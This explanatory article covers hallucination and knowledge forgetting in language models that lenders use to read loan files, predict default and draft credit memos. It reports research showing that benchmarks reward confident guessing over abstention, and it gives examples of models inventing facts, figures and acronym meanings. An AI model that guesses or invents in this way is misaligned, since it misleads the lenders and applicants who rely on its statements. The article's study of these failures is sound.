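# Hallucination and knowledge forgetting in language models used for credit decisions

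## What do lenders use language models for, and how can they fail?

A language model is a computer model trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Banks and other lenders use language models to pull figures from loan files, estimate which borrowers will fail to repay, and draft the memos and letters that go with a decision.

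Language models used in lending have two important weaknesses. The first is hallucination, which is output presented as fact that contradicts the material supplied to the model, or that has no support in either that material or the world. The second is forgetting, in which a model loses knowledge or skills it had before. This may happen when a lender or software supplier trains the model further on credit data. Either failure can put a wrong figure in a loan file, and the lender may then refuse an applicant a loan or grant one they cannot repay.

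### What a credit decision involves

A credit decision starts with an application, in which a person or company asks for an amount, states a purpose and declares income and debts. The lender collects supporting documents (payslips, bank statements, tax returns, company accounts) and usually buys a record of past borrowing from a credit bureau. From this information it calculates a score, which estimates how likely the borrower is to default (fail to repay as agreed). The lender compares the score with a cut-off and with its own policy rules, then approves the application, refuses it or changes the terms. A US lender that refuses must send an adverse-action notice stating its reasons. After paying out the loan, the lender monitors the account for missed payments.

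Anyone predicting default must first define it. *LendNova* (Shamsi, Novokmet and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for scoring Canadian credit card customers, counts a default if the account falls 90 days behind within 18 months or the lender writes off the debt in that time. A different window or threshold would give a different default rate for the same customers.

Gradient-boosted trees are a standard tool for calculating credit scores from tables of data. The method combines many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions (is the card balance above 80% of the limit?), and each new tree corrects part of the error that the earlier ones left. LightGBM and XGBoost are two common implementations. These trees need numbers or categories in columns, but a loan file also holds letters, notes and accounts. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk*, a textbook chapter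 on consumer lending, estimates that roughly two-thirds of what an experienced underwriter uses is unstructured material like this. Lenders use language models to process it.

### Reading files, predicting default, writing memos

The most ordinary use is reading documents. Cyber Daily's *Westpac using AWS AI agents for lending and processing* (2026) reported that Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks, was using five AI agents in its lending processes by August 2026. An agent is software that can plan and carry out a series of steps, and it is typically built around a language model. Westpac handles more than 32,000 payslips a week. According to iTnews' *Westpac plugs five AWS AI agents into core lending processes*, the agents classify each payslip, extract the data, calculate income and check the result against bank policy, while another agent sorts the transactions on bank statements.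 A banker receives the output and continues the application. In Singapore, OCBC's *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data* describes a tool that analyses long documents for corporate bankers during credit assessment and cuts their preparation time by up to 30%.

Staff can also use a language model to look up the lender's own rules. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* rates this the most valuable and least risky current use, because the model answers policy questions with citations and takes no part in the credit decision.

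Predicting default is a different task because the output is a number, or a yes or no, about the future. Nubank, the largest digital bank in Latin America, uses a model called nuFormer in live lending. nuFormer is related to language models but not quite one, since it uses a transformer, the type of network behind them, but learns from customers' transactions. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) explains that each purchase becomes a short string of special symbols for its amount and time, together with the words of its description. In June 2026 Nubank (2026) described the model as live in its largest credit segment in Brazil. By August, according to Nubank's *Nu Holdings Ltd. Reports Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026), it covered credit cards in Brazil and Mexico and unsecured loans in Brazil. Its record has little bearing on hallucination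 because it produces scores, not summaries of customers' files for bankers to rely on.

Most public evidence on using general-purpose language models for prediction comes from research. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) covers 60 papers on language models in credit risk from 2020 to 2025. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* describes the evidence from production use as mostly internal to lenders, and argues that nobody has yet shown enough evidence to justify replacing a conventional scoring model with a language model.

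Lenders have taken the use of language models for writing furthest in corporate lending, where a banker must set out the case for a loan in a credit memo. At DBS, Southeast Asia's largest bank by assets, a chain of roughly 70 to 80 agents assembles these memos. The agents go through a 120-page annual report, a sustainability report of similar length, the client's financials and an industry analysis, which used to take a banker days, according to Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own*. The banker checks the draft by questioning the system through a chat window and asking for supporting evidence. The bank also limits how many steps any chain of agents may take and places checks between stages. The credit manager makes the final decision, as The Business Times reported in May 2026 from an interview with the bank's chief executive.

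Rojan (2026) reported in August that DBS had extended the tool from 150 pilot users to about 1,500 employees. Memos and related credit work can take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*, and the bank wants to cut that time by at least 30%. For a manager who spends 40% of the week on this work, a 30% cut would free about an eighth of the week. DBS has not yet reported results against this target. TBC Bank, which lends in Georgia and Uzbekistan, makes a larger claim. Its deputy chief executive told S&P Global (2025) that AI now carries out 60% to 70% of the credit paper process in corporate banking, including company analysis and financial assessments.

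In consumer lending, the main writing task for language models is the adverse-action notice. Another method first picks out the reasons for the refusal, and the language model then turns them into readable prose. This works only if the model keeps to the reasons it receives.

It is unclear how common these uses are. ECB Banking Supervision (2025), which oversees the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 banks, 10 of which used AI for credit scoring. In February 2026 it put the share of large banks using AI in some form above 85%. But "AI" in such counts can include gradient-boosted trees, so neither figure shows how many banks use language models. A survey by the credit bureau Experian comes closer to measuring this. *AI adoption is surging, but are lenders' data systems ready?* (Barnes, 2026) reports that 72% of the 102 senior decision-makers surveyed in Australian lending said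 they used agents to support underwriters with recommendations, and only 3% called their data fully ready for AI. Experian sells data and software to lenders, which is a reason to treat the 72% figure with some caution.

### From loan file to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next in a text. The software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. After the words "The applicant's monthly income is", a model with a payslip in its input will normally give the payslip's figure most of the probability. Without a payslip, the model still calculates probabilities, and some plausible number may well be the most likely continuation.

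Much credit data sits in tables, so someone has to write each row out as text before a language model can process it. A row with an income of 3,800, a loan of 12,000 and one late payment might become "The applicant earns 3,800 euros a month, asks for 12,000 euros and has paid late once. Will this applicant default? Answer yes or no." This text is the prompt, and whoever writes it chooses the wording. The prompt in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) begins "I want you to act as a borrower with the following credit profile". Shamsi and colleagues used software to translate raw bureau records, which are long strings of codes, into a plain-English "credit story" for the language model.

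The lender can use the resulting "yes" or "no" directly, or it can compare the probabilities that the model gave to the two words and use them as a score. These are probabilities of tokens, so a probability of 0.9 for "yes" does not mean a 90% chance of default. To estimate that chance, the lender first has to calibrate the score against past borrowers' repayment records.

A lender can fine-tune an existing model by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples for a particular use, such as several thousand loan records with known outcomes. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

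LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices (grids of numbers). Where the original model multiplies its input by a matrix W₀, the adapted model uses W₀ + BA. B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so their product has the same dimensions as W₀ but takes far fewer numbers to specify. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* calculates the difference for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, roughly the size in a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million entries, while LoRA with an inner width of 8 trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256. B starts out as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. Training leaves W₀ unchanged but can still change the model's behavior, because the output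 depends on the sum W₀ + BA.

### Ranking good and bad borrowers

Most studies of default prediction report a measure called ROC-AUC. It is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case (here, a borrower who defaults) above a random negative one (a borrower who repays). Suppose a model scores five borrowers:

| Borrower | Predicted risk of default | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | defaulted |
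| B | 40% | repaid |
| C | 30% | defaulted |
| D | 20% | repaid |
| E | 10% | repaid |

Two borrowers defaulted and three repaid, which makes six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The model gave the defaulter the higher risk in every pair except C and B, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the percentages. If the model halved every percentage in the table, the ROC-AUC would stay at 0.83, but a lender that believed the new percentages would expect half as many defaults and might charge too little interest.

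Scores on real loans are often lower than in this toy case. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri et al. (2025) measured 0.73 for LightGBM and 0.67 for Gemma-2-9B on a loan repayment task. Gemma-2-9B is an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, and it was prompted without any example loans. Lenders care about small differences on this scale. Braithwaite and colleagues reported a relative improvement of 1.25% for nuFormer, which would take a model from 0.80 to 0.81.

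### Hallucination in a loan file

The simplest kind of hallucination contradicts the applicant's file. For example, the model's summary might give monthly pay as 5,200 euros when the payslip shows 4,200, an error anyone can see by opening the payslip.

In another kind of error, the model adds something that has no basis anywhere. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, gives a hypothetical example in its guidance on AI risks, in which a system summarising a loan application includes a bankruptcy that never happened and the lender wrongly refuses the loan. The guidance also describes a hypothetical compliance chatbot that cites a non-existent clause of a US banking law, a risk for any lender that uses a model to answer policy questions.

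A model can also answer without the document it needs. Suppose a lender requires two years of tax returns from self-employed applicants, but one applicant's file contains only one year's return. Asked for the average income over both years, the model gives a figure anyway. It should have abstained, which means declining to answer when the evidence is insufficient. Even if the figure is correct, the lender has no document to support it. Incomplete files are common. According to iTnews, Westpac's customers sometimes upload the wrong document or an outdated payslip.

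The definition of hallucination excludes omissions and true statements drawn from outside knowledge. A credit memo may correctly mention a competitor's new factory that appears nowhere in the client's file. This is not a hallucination because the statement is true, even though a strict comparison with the file would flag it. A summary that leaves out a real bankruptcy is a bad summary, but it contains no false statement unless it also describes the credit history as clean.

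At Westpac and DBS, a banker sees the output before anyone acts on it. This safeguard depends on the banker noticing errors, such as a wrong income figure, and FINOS warns that fluent, confident wording makes inaccuracies hard for users to recognise.

### Forgetting

Suppose a bank starts with a general language model that can work out a debt-to-income ratio from a payslip and a list of loans. The bank fine-tunes the model on 50,000 borrower records, each with the single word "good" or "bad" as the correct answer. Afterwards the model sorts borrowers better, but when a credit officer asks for a debt-to-income ratio, it returns a wrong number or the word "good". Researchers call this loss of a skill through further training "forgetting", "catastrophic forgetting" or "knowledge forgetting".

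Showing that a model has forgotten something requires running the same test before and after further training. A model that could never calculate a ratio has not forgotten how to do it. A scoring model that does worse because a recession changed which borrowers default has not forgotten anything either, because its weights are the same. Forgetting can lead to hallucination, however, because a model that can no longer calculate a ratio may still produce figures for it in equally confident wording.

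### Why a wrong forecast is neither

A default by a borrower scored as safe is an ordinary forecasting error. Suppose a model gives a borrower a 3% risk of default, the bank lends, and she defaults after losing her job. The model made no false statement about her file and lost no earlier knowledge. If its estimates are well calibrated, about three in every hundred borrowers with her score will default.

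A lender can check a factual claim on the day the model produces it, by comparing a stated income with a payslip or a reported bankruptcy with court records. It can't check a repayment forecast that day because no record of the outcome exists yet. It can judge forecasts only later and over many borrowers, with measures such as ROC-AUC.

Both errors can occur in one case. A model might hallucinate a bankruptcy and then rate the applicant as high-risk because of it. The rating is a forecast, and it could turn out to be right even though the bankruptcy is invented.

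Golec and AlabdulJalil's review includes ZiGong, a credit language model whose developers aimed to reduce hallucination. Lenders would have good reason to want such a model if it ranked borrowers better than its predecessors. But someone would still have to count its false statements to learn whether it hallucinates less.

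## Why do language models make confident false statements?

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights so that it gives high probability to the text in a large collection of documents. In post-training, they train it further to follow instructions, answer questions and make fewer errors. False statements can originate in pretraining, and post-training removes only some of them.

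### Facts that appear once

A pretrained model rarely misspells a common word, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout its training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, but even if the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model can still complete the sentence "She was born on", and any date would read equally well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

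Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explain such errors by comparing two tasks: producing a true statement, and judging whether a given statement is true. They prove that a pretrained model that does badly at judging must also do badly at producing. The proof divides all plausible statements on a subject into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. It then imagines a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are random errors. A language model becomes a judge if we count it as answering "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is:

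error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model generates statements it gives a probability above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its fit to the training text just by rescaling those probabilities.

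The factor of two follows from considering each way the model can misjudge a statement. If it accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the statement's share of the test. If it rejects true statements, it does so because it gives them low probabilities. A calibrated model generates low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text. The true ones account for little of this output, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false.

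For example, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date's probability falls below it. The model therefore rejects every statement in the test and is wrong about the true ones, which make up half of it. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. Guessing a date at random would also be wrong about 99.7% of the time (364 in 365).

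Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler rule for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A pretrained model should hallucinate on at least roughly the share of these facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many others they have not yet seen. Pretrained models seldom get national capitals wrong because nearly all of them appear many times in the training data.

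A model's training text may include thousands of documents that give the location of a large bank's headquarters, but only one filing that gives a small company's turnover. A private applicant's salary probably doesn't appear in the training text at all, so the model can only guess it unless it is given the payslip.

The rule does not cover every invented fact. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the argument, points out that models have often made up book and article references, even though most publications appear in many places. It suggests that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Training text also contains many false statements, which models can reproduce.

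### Why guessing pays

Developers could use post-training to make a model say "I don't know" more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, discourage this. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

Suppose a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, a correct answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns none. With no penalty for errors, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, which is better than saying "I don't know". If an error loses one point, guessing averages 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 points, which is worse. In general, if an error loses L points, guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L).

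| Penalty for an error | Average score of a guess that is right 20% of the time | Chance of being right above which guessing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | 90% |

Suppose a model is asked which of several income bands the applicant falls into in each of 100 loan files, all missing a payslip. A model that always picks the most likely band for the applicant's job might be right in 20 files. If grading counts only correct answers, it scores 20, while a model that reports the missing payslip every time scores zero. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the guessing model scores −60 and the other still scores zero. A lender would probably set a higher penalty, because asking for a payslip takes only an email and a wrong income can lead to a loan the applicant can't repay.

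The same grading favours specific answers over vague ones. "September 30" can earn a point on a question about a date, but "sometime in autumn" can't, even when it is true. This may partly explain why false answers so often show no sign of doubt.

Accuracy scores can hide errors. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made more than three times as many errors.

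In February 2026, researchers tested a simple safeguard on four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. Accuracy fell for all four models, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. With a one-point penalty for errors, however, all four scored higher. Gemini's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 because its error rate fell from about 28% to 9%.

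The questions also included the scoring rule. The models abstained more as the penalties rose, but not enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

These experiments show that common tests favour guessing, but not how much of the hallucination in today's products comes from developers trying to raise test scores. No one has tested this by training two otherwise identical models under different grading. Some developers have begun to count errors separately. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, which Kalai and colleagues cite, uses a net score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

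### Errors with numbers and tables

A missing document can't explain a wrong figure when the right one is in the file. Suppose a company applying for a loan submits these accounts:

| € thousands | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,200 | 3,900 |
| Operating profit | 310 | (120) |
| Interest paid | 60 | 75 |

If software turns a company's financial table into plain text, the model may receive something like "€ thousands 2024 2025 Revenue 4,200 3,900 Operating profit 310 (120) Interest paid 60 75". Accountants put negative numbers in brackets, so the company made an operating loss of €120,000 in 2025. To report this correctly, the model has to connect the 120 with a row label, a year, a unit and a pair of brackets, some of which may be far away in a long report.

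Each of these connections can fail. If the model takes the figure from the wrong row, it may report €75,000, which is the interest. If it loses the unit, it reports a loss of €120. If it ignores the brackets, it reports a profit of €120,000, and a credit memo then describes a loss-making company as profitable. All three answers are fluent and use numbers that appear in the accounts.

The model can also copy every figure correctly and then do the wrong calculation. Revenue fell by 300, which is 7.1% of the 2024 figure, but a model that divides by the 2025 figure gets 7.7%. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), includes a simpler example in which a model answers 50 instead of 30 to 5 + 5 × 5, as if the addition came first.

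Kalai and colleagues attribute some of these errors to a poor model, meaning one that represents the problem in an unsuitable form. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, one. Models often receive long numbers in pieces too, so writing out the steps of a calculation can also help, though not if the first step takes a figure from the wrong row.

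Intermediate steps can also contain errors. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026), written at CIBC, a large Canadian bank, includes an invented example in which a model correctly recommends refusing a mortgage but cites a ratio limit of 0.7 when the guideline's limit is 0.6. Anyone who checked only the decision would miss the error, and the same wrong limit could produce a wrong decision for the next applicant. Pesaranghader and Li also warn that a model may assign nearly all its probability to one wrong answer and repeat it every time. Asking twice, as in the safeguard above, would not catch such an error.

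### When the usual case replaces the particular one

Some false answers fit most of a question but ignore one detail. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, for outstanding female AI scientists. Its answers included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are both men. Zhang and colleagues call this knowledge overshadowing. One condition in the question, here "AI scientist", overshadows another, here "female", so the model gives nearly the same answer as it would without the second condition.

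To test whether lopsided training data cause false statements, researchers fine-tuned five open models of up to 7 billion parameters on sets of made-up facts. In each set, one kind of statement outnumbered another by between 10 to 1 and 100 to 1. They measured how often a model wrongly gave the common answer to the rare question, relative to how often it correctly gave that answer to the common question. As the imbalance grew, this rate rose in Llama-2-7B from 45.7% to 70.5% for questions about when an event happened, and from 72.7% to 83.0% for questions containing "not". The training data included the rare facts, so missing facts don't explain these errors. Larger models generally did worse, but even the largest was small by today's standards, and the result may not carry over to leading models.

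Suppose a bank lends employees up to 4.5 times their income and contractors up to 3.5 times, and its documents mention the employee limit far more often. A model fine-tuned on those documents might give 4.5 as the limit for contractors.

Acronyms carry a similar risk, because many have several meanings. In a mortgage file, LTV means loan-to-value, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, but in marketing it means lifetime value. *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance* (Kang and Liu, 2023) reports an early test in which models were asked to expand 192 financial acronyms. GPT-4 got 82.5% right, and the version of Llama-2-7B without chat training got 50.1%. GPT-4 was marked wrong for expanding TIF as "Time in Force", which is how long an order to buy or sell shares remains open, because the answer key had "Tax Increment Financing". Both meanings are financial, so without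 context it is debatable whether the answer was wrong.

Kang and Liu's other tests give clearer evidence of guessing. They asked models for the prices of 70 stocks on particular past dates. The chat version of Llama-2-7B gave a price every time and was never exactly right, with an average error of more than $6,000. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 declined every question. When asked to name the company behind a stock symbol, GPT-4 declined 42.3% of the time and got 90.4% of the rest right. Grading on accuracy alone would have given it a score of about 52%.

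Later models still invent meanings for acronyms. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model what PGGB stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer, and Claude's was an investment fund supposedly listed on the New York Stock Exchange. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, a set of lecture notes (Horokh and Rizzo, March 2026), records that the older Claude Sonnet 4 answered "Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E)" for the same letters. The model appears to have replaced an obscure name with a familiar one, though nobody tested whether overshadowing was the cause. The models were given PGGB without context, whereas a loan file usually gives some clue to what an acronym means. Repeating the 2023 acronym test on current models, with the terms placed in real credit documents, would be more informative for lenders.

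### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that every language model must hallucinate, under a particular definition of the word. The proof assumes a world in which each possible input has exactly one correct output. A model hallucinates if it gives the wrong output for even one input.

The proof lists the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and the inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the correct answer to s₀ as something other than what h₀ gives, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than what h₁ gives, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each input must instead differ from the outputs of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong infinitely often.

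The proof is valid, but its assumptions don't match the conditions of credit decisions. It chooses the correct answers after looking at the models' outputs, whereas an applicant's salary doesn't depend on what a model outputs. It also counts only one output as correct, so "I don't know" is normally an error. And "infinitely many" errors need not be frequent. A model that failed only on inputs longer than a million pages would fail on infinitely many inputs, but no lender would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which a single set of correct answers causes all language models to make errors, but it also argues that such errors can be made statistically negligible.

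*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a calibrated model that predicts text well should hallucinate at some rate even under ideal conditions. Post-training can make a model less calibrated in exchange for fewer false statements, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else.

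A language model can avoid errors by answering very little. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a model facing a question it can't answer must either refuse, and so be incomplete, or answer wrongly. For a lender, a wrong answer is much worse than a refusal because it may go straight into the decision, whereas a refusal sends the banker back to the documents.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, works out how much a program must leave unanswered to avoid false answers in areas of mathematics where no program can settle every yes-or-no question. A program that may abstain can avoid all false answers there, but it can't also answer every question in certain sets. For example, a program that never errs must abstain on some of the statements that a sufficiently rich theory of arithmetic can prove or refute, even though each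 has a definite answer.

This limit does not apply in simpler areas, such as arithmetic with only addition, where a program can in principle answer every question correctly. Adding up the payslips in a file and comparing the total with a fixed threshold is one such task, so none of these theorems implies that a lender's system must get it wrong. But Imamura points out that a given language model may not behave like a correct program, even when one exists.

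## What does fine-tuning on credit data do to a model's earlier knowledge?

Fine-tuning on credit data can damage a model's earlier knowledge because it changes weights that the model also uses to answer every other question. The credit examples don't test whether those other answers are still right.

### How new training damages old skills

At each training step, the software moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the current examples. Suppose raising one weight by 0.01 lowers the error on borrower records by 0.02 but raises the error on debt-to-income questions by 0.03. The software still raises the weight, because it calculates the error only on the borrower records.

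The full effect on an old skill is a sum over all the weights. For a small step it is roughly:

change in old error ≈ −η × (g_new · g_old)

Here g_new lists how strongly the error on the new examples responds to each weight, g_old does the same for the old skill, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The old skill improves along with the new one if the sum is positive and gets worse if it is negative.

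The bank in the earlier example fine-tunes a model on 50,000 borrower records, each with the answer "good" or "bad". Questions about debt-to-income ratios mention incomes and debts, as the records do, so they probably rely on many of the same weights. None of the records has a ratio as its answer, so the training error stays the same even if the model can no longer calculate one. LoRA can also cause forgetting, because the matrices it adds change the same outputs.

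### How much general knowledge do models lose?

In an early paper, *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023), Luo, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned open models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters on five tasks in a row: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining how sentences relate, and writing headlines. After each task, they tested the models' general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from science to the humanities.

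Their measure, FG, is the average percentage fall in a score over the five stages:

FG = (1/5) × Σ (R₀ − Rₘ)/R₀ × 100%

R₀ is the score before any fine-tuning and Rₘ is the score after task m. If there are several tests, FG is the average over them. A model that starts at 40 and scores 30 after every task has an FG of 25%. A model that stays at 40 for four tasks and drops to 30 after the fifth and last has an FG of only 5%, although both end at 30.

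The score of LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023, fell from 37.27 to 24.05, a drop of 35.5%. The model's FG was almost the same, at 34.57%, because it lost much of its knowledge in the first task. Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B after fine-tuning on 52,000 varied instructions, fell from 39.29 to 29.88, a drop of 24.0%. Its decline was more gradual, so its FG was 18.14%. Luo and colleagues concluded that varied instruction training helps a model keep its knowledge. But BLOOMZ-7.1B, which had received such training, had a higher FG than BLOOM-7.1B, which had not.

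FG can be misleading on this exam. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 on average. LLaMA-7B's final score was slightly below that, so it shows no sign of remaining knowledge, even though an FG of about 35% seems to mean that the model lost only a third of what it knew.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | FG | Points above chance before | Points above chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
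| BLOOMZ-1.1B | 27.19 | 23.84 | 9.54% | 2.19 | −1.16 |
| BLOOMZ-1.7B | 28.72 | 24.52 | 10.72% | 3.72 | −0.48 |
| BLOOMZ-3B | 30.04 | 24.29 | 14.63% | 5.04 | −0.71 |
| BLOOMZ-7.1B | 33.08 | 25.61 | 18.37% | 8.08 | 0.61 |
| LLaMA-7B | 37.27 | 24.05 | 34.57% | 12.27 | −0.95 |
| Alpaca-7B | 39.29 | 29.88 | 18.14% | 14.29 | 4.88 |

Luo and colleagues also reported that larger models forget more, and the FG values for the four BLOOMZ models rise with size. But they noted that all four ended near chance, a score of 25. The smallest model could lose only about 8% of its score before reaching that level, and the largest about 24%.

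Reading comprehension allows a fairer comparison because even the smallest BLOOMZ model started well above chance. Its score fell from 36.77 to 27.28, and the largest model's score fell from 48.79 to 33.05. FG is again higher for the larger model. But these questions also have four options, so guessing would score about 25. The smaller model lost about 81% of its margin above that level, compared with about 66% for the larger one.

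Later results suggest the opposite. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, gave three models the same further training. TinyLlama-1.1B started below chance on MMLU and barely changed, so its scores can't be used to measure forgetting. Llama-2-7B fell from 40.53 to 31.13, and Llama-2-13B fell from 48.15 to 28.23. The larger model's higher starting score can't fully explain its bigger drop, because it also ended with the lower score. With one pair of models supporting each conclusion, it is unclear whether size makes forgetting worse.

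The kind of new data mattered. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on a text-simplification set, which differed more from the model's earlier instructions, its MMLU score dropped to 23.31. Borrower records with one-word answers are also very different from general instructions, so they might do similar damage.

### When learning new facts brings back wrong answers

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied the link between forgetting and hallucination in PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They first asked the model each of a large set of factual questions 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 question-answer pairs with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered other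 facts, so the model could answer them only from what it already knew.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. It did best on the test after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. With further training it learned the rest, and its test accuracy fell.

Accuracy fell most when every training fact was unknown to the model. On test questions that the original model had reliably answered, it dropped from 95.6% at the best point in training to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. A model trained for just as long on well-known facts still scored 98.4% on those questions, so the length of training alone doesn't explain the drop.

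Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern across their training sets in a formula:

test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. When half the set is unknown, learning all the unknown facts raises U from 0 to 0.5, which should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the actual run with such a set, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8%.

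That experiment used a single model, but in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the smallest on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%.

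This suggests that a lender could teach a model a new answer format without making it forget many facts, as long as the examples contain few new facts. But the test questions in this experiment had the same format as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't rule out the broader losses that Luo and colleagues measured after training on headlines and dialogue.

The effect was smaller with ordinary instruction data. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 82.0% of a set of factual questions correctly before training and 79.5% after training on 15,000 varied instructions. The highest score across the experiments was 86.9%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) also reproduced Gekhman and colleagues' effect in general instruction data.

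### Why new facts disturb old ones

One explanation concerns attention, the part of a model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the details of 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions. In some runs, every question about one attribute, such as the university, was about someone the model had never encountered.

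Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people the model had already learned about. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real-world facts also fell, but by less. The model was paying less attention to the person's name and relying more on the surrounding words. If asked where someone studied, such a model would tend to give a plausible university for that form of question, whoever the person was. When Dang and colleagues penalized changes in the output of the attention layers, the model made fewer errors on the affected attribute, which suggests that the shift in attention helped cause the errors.

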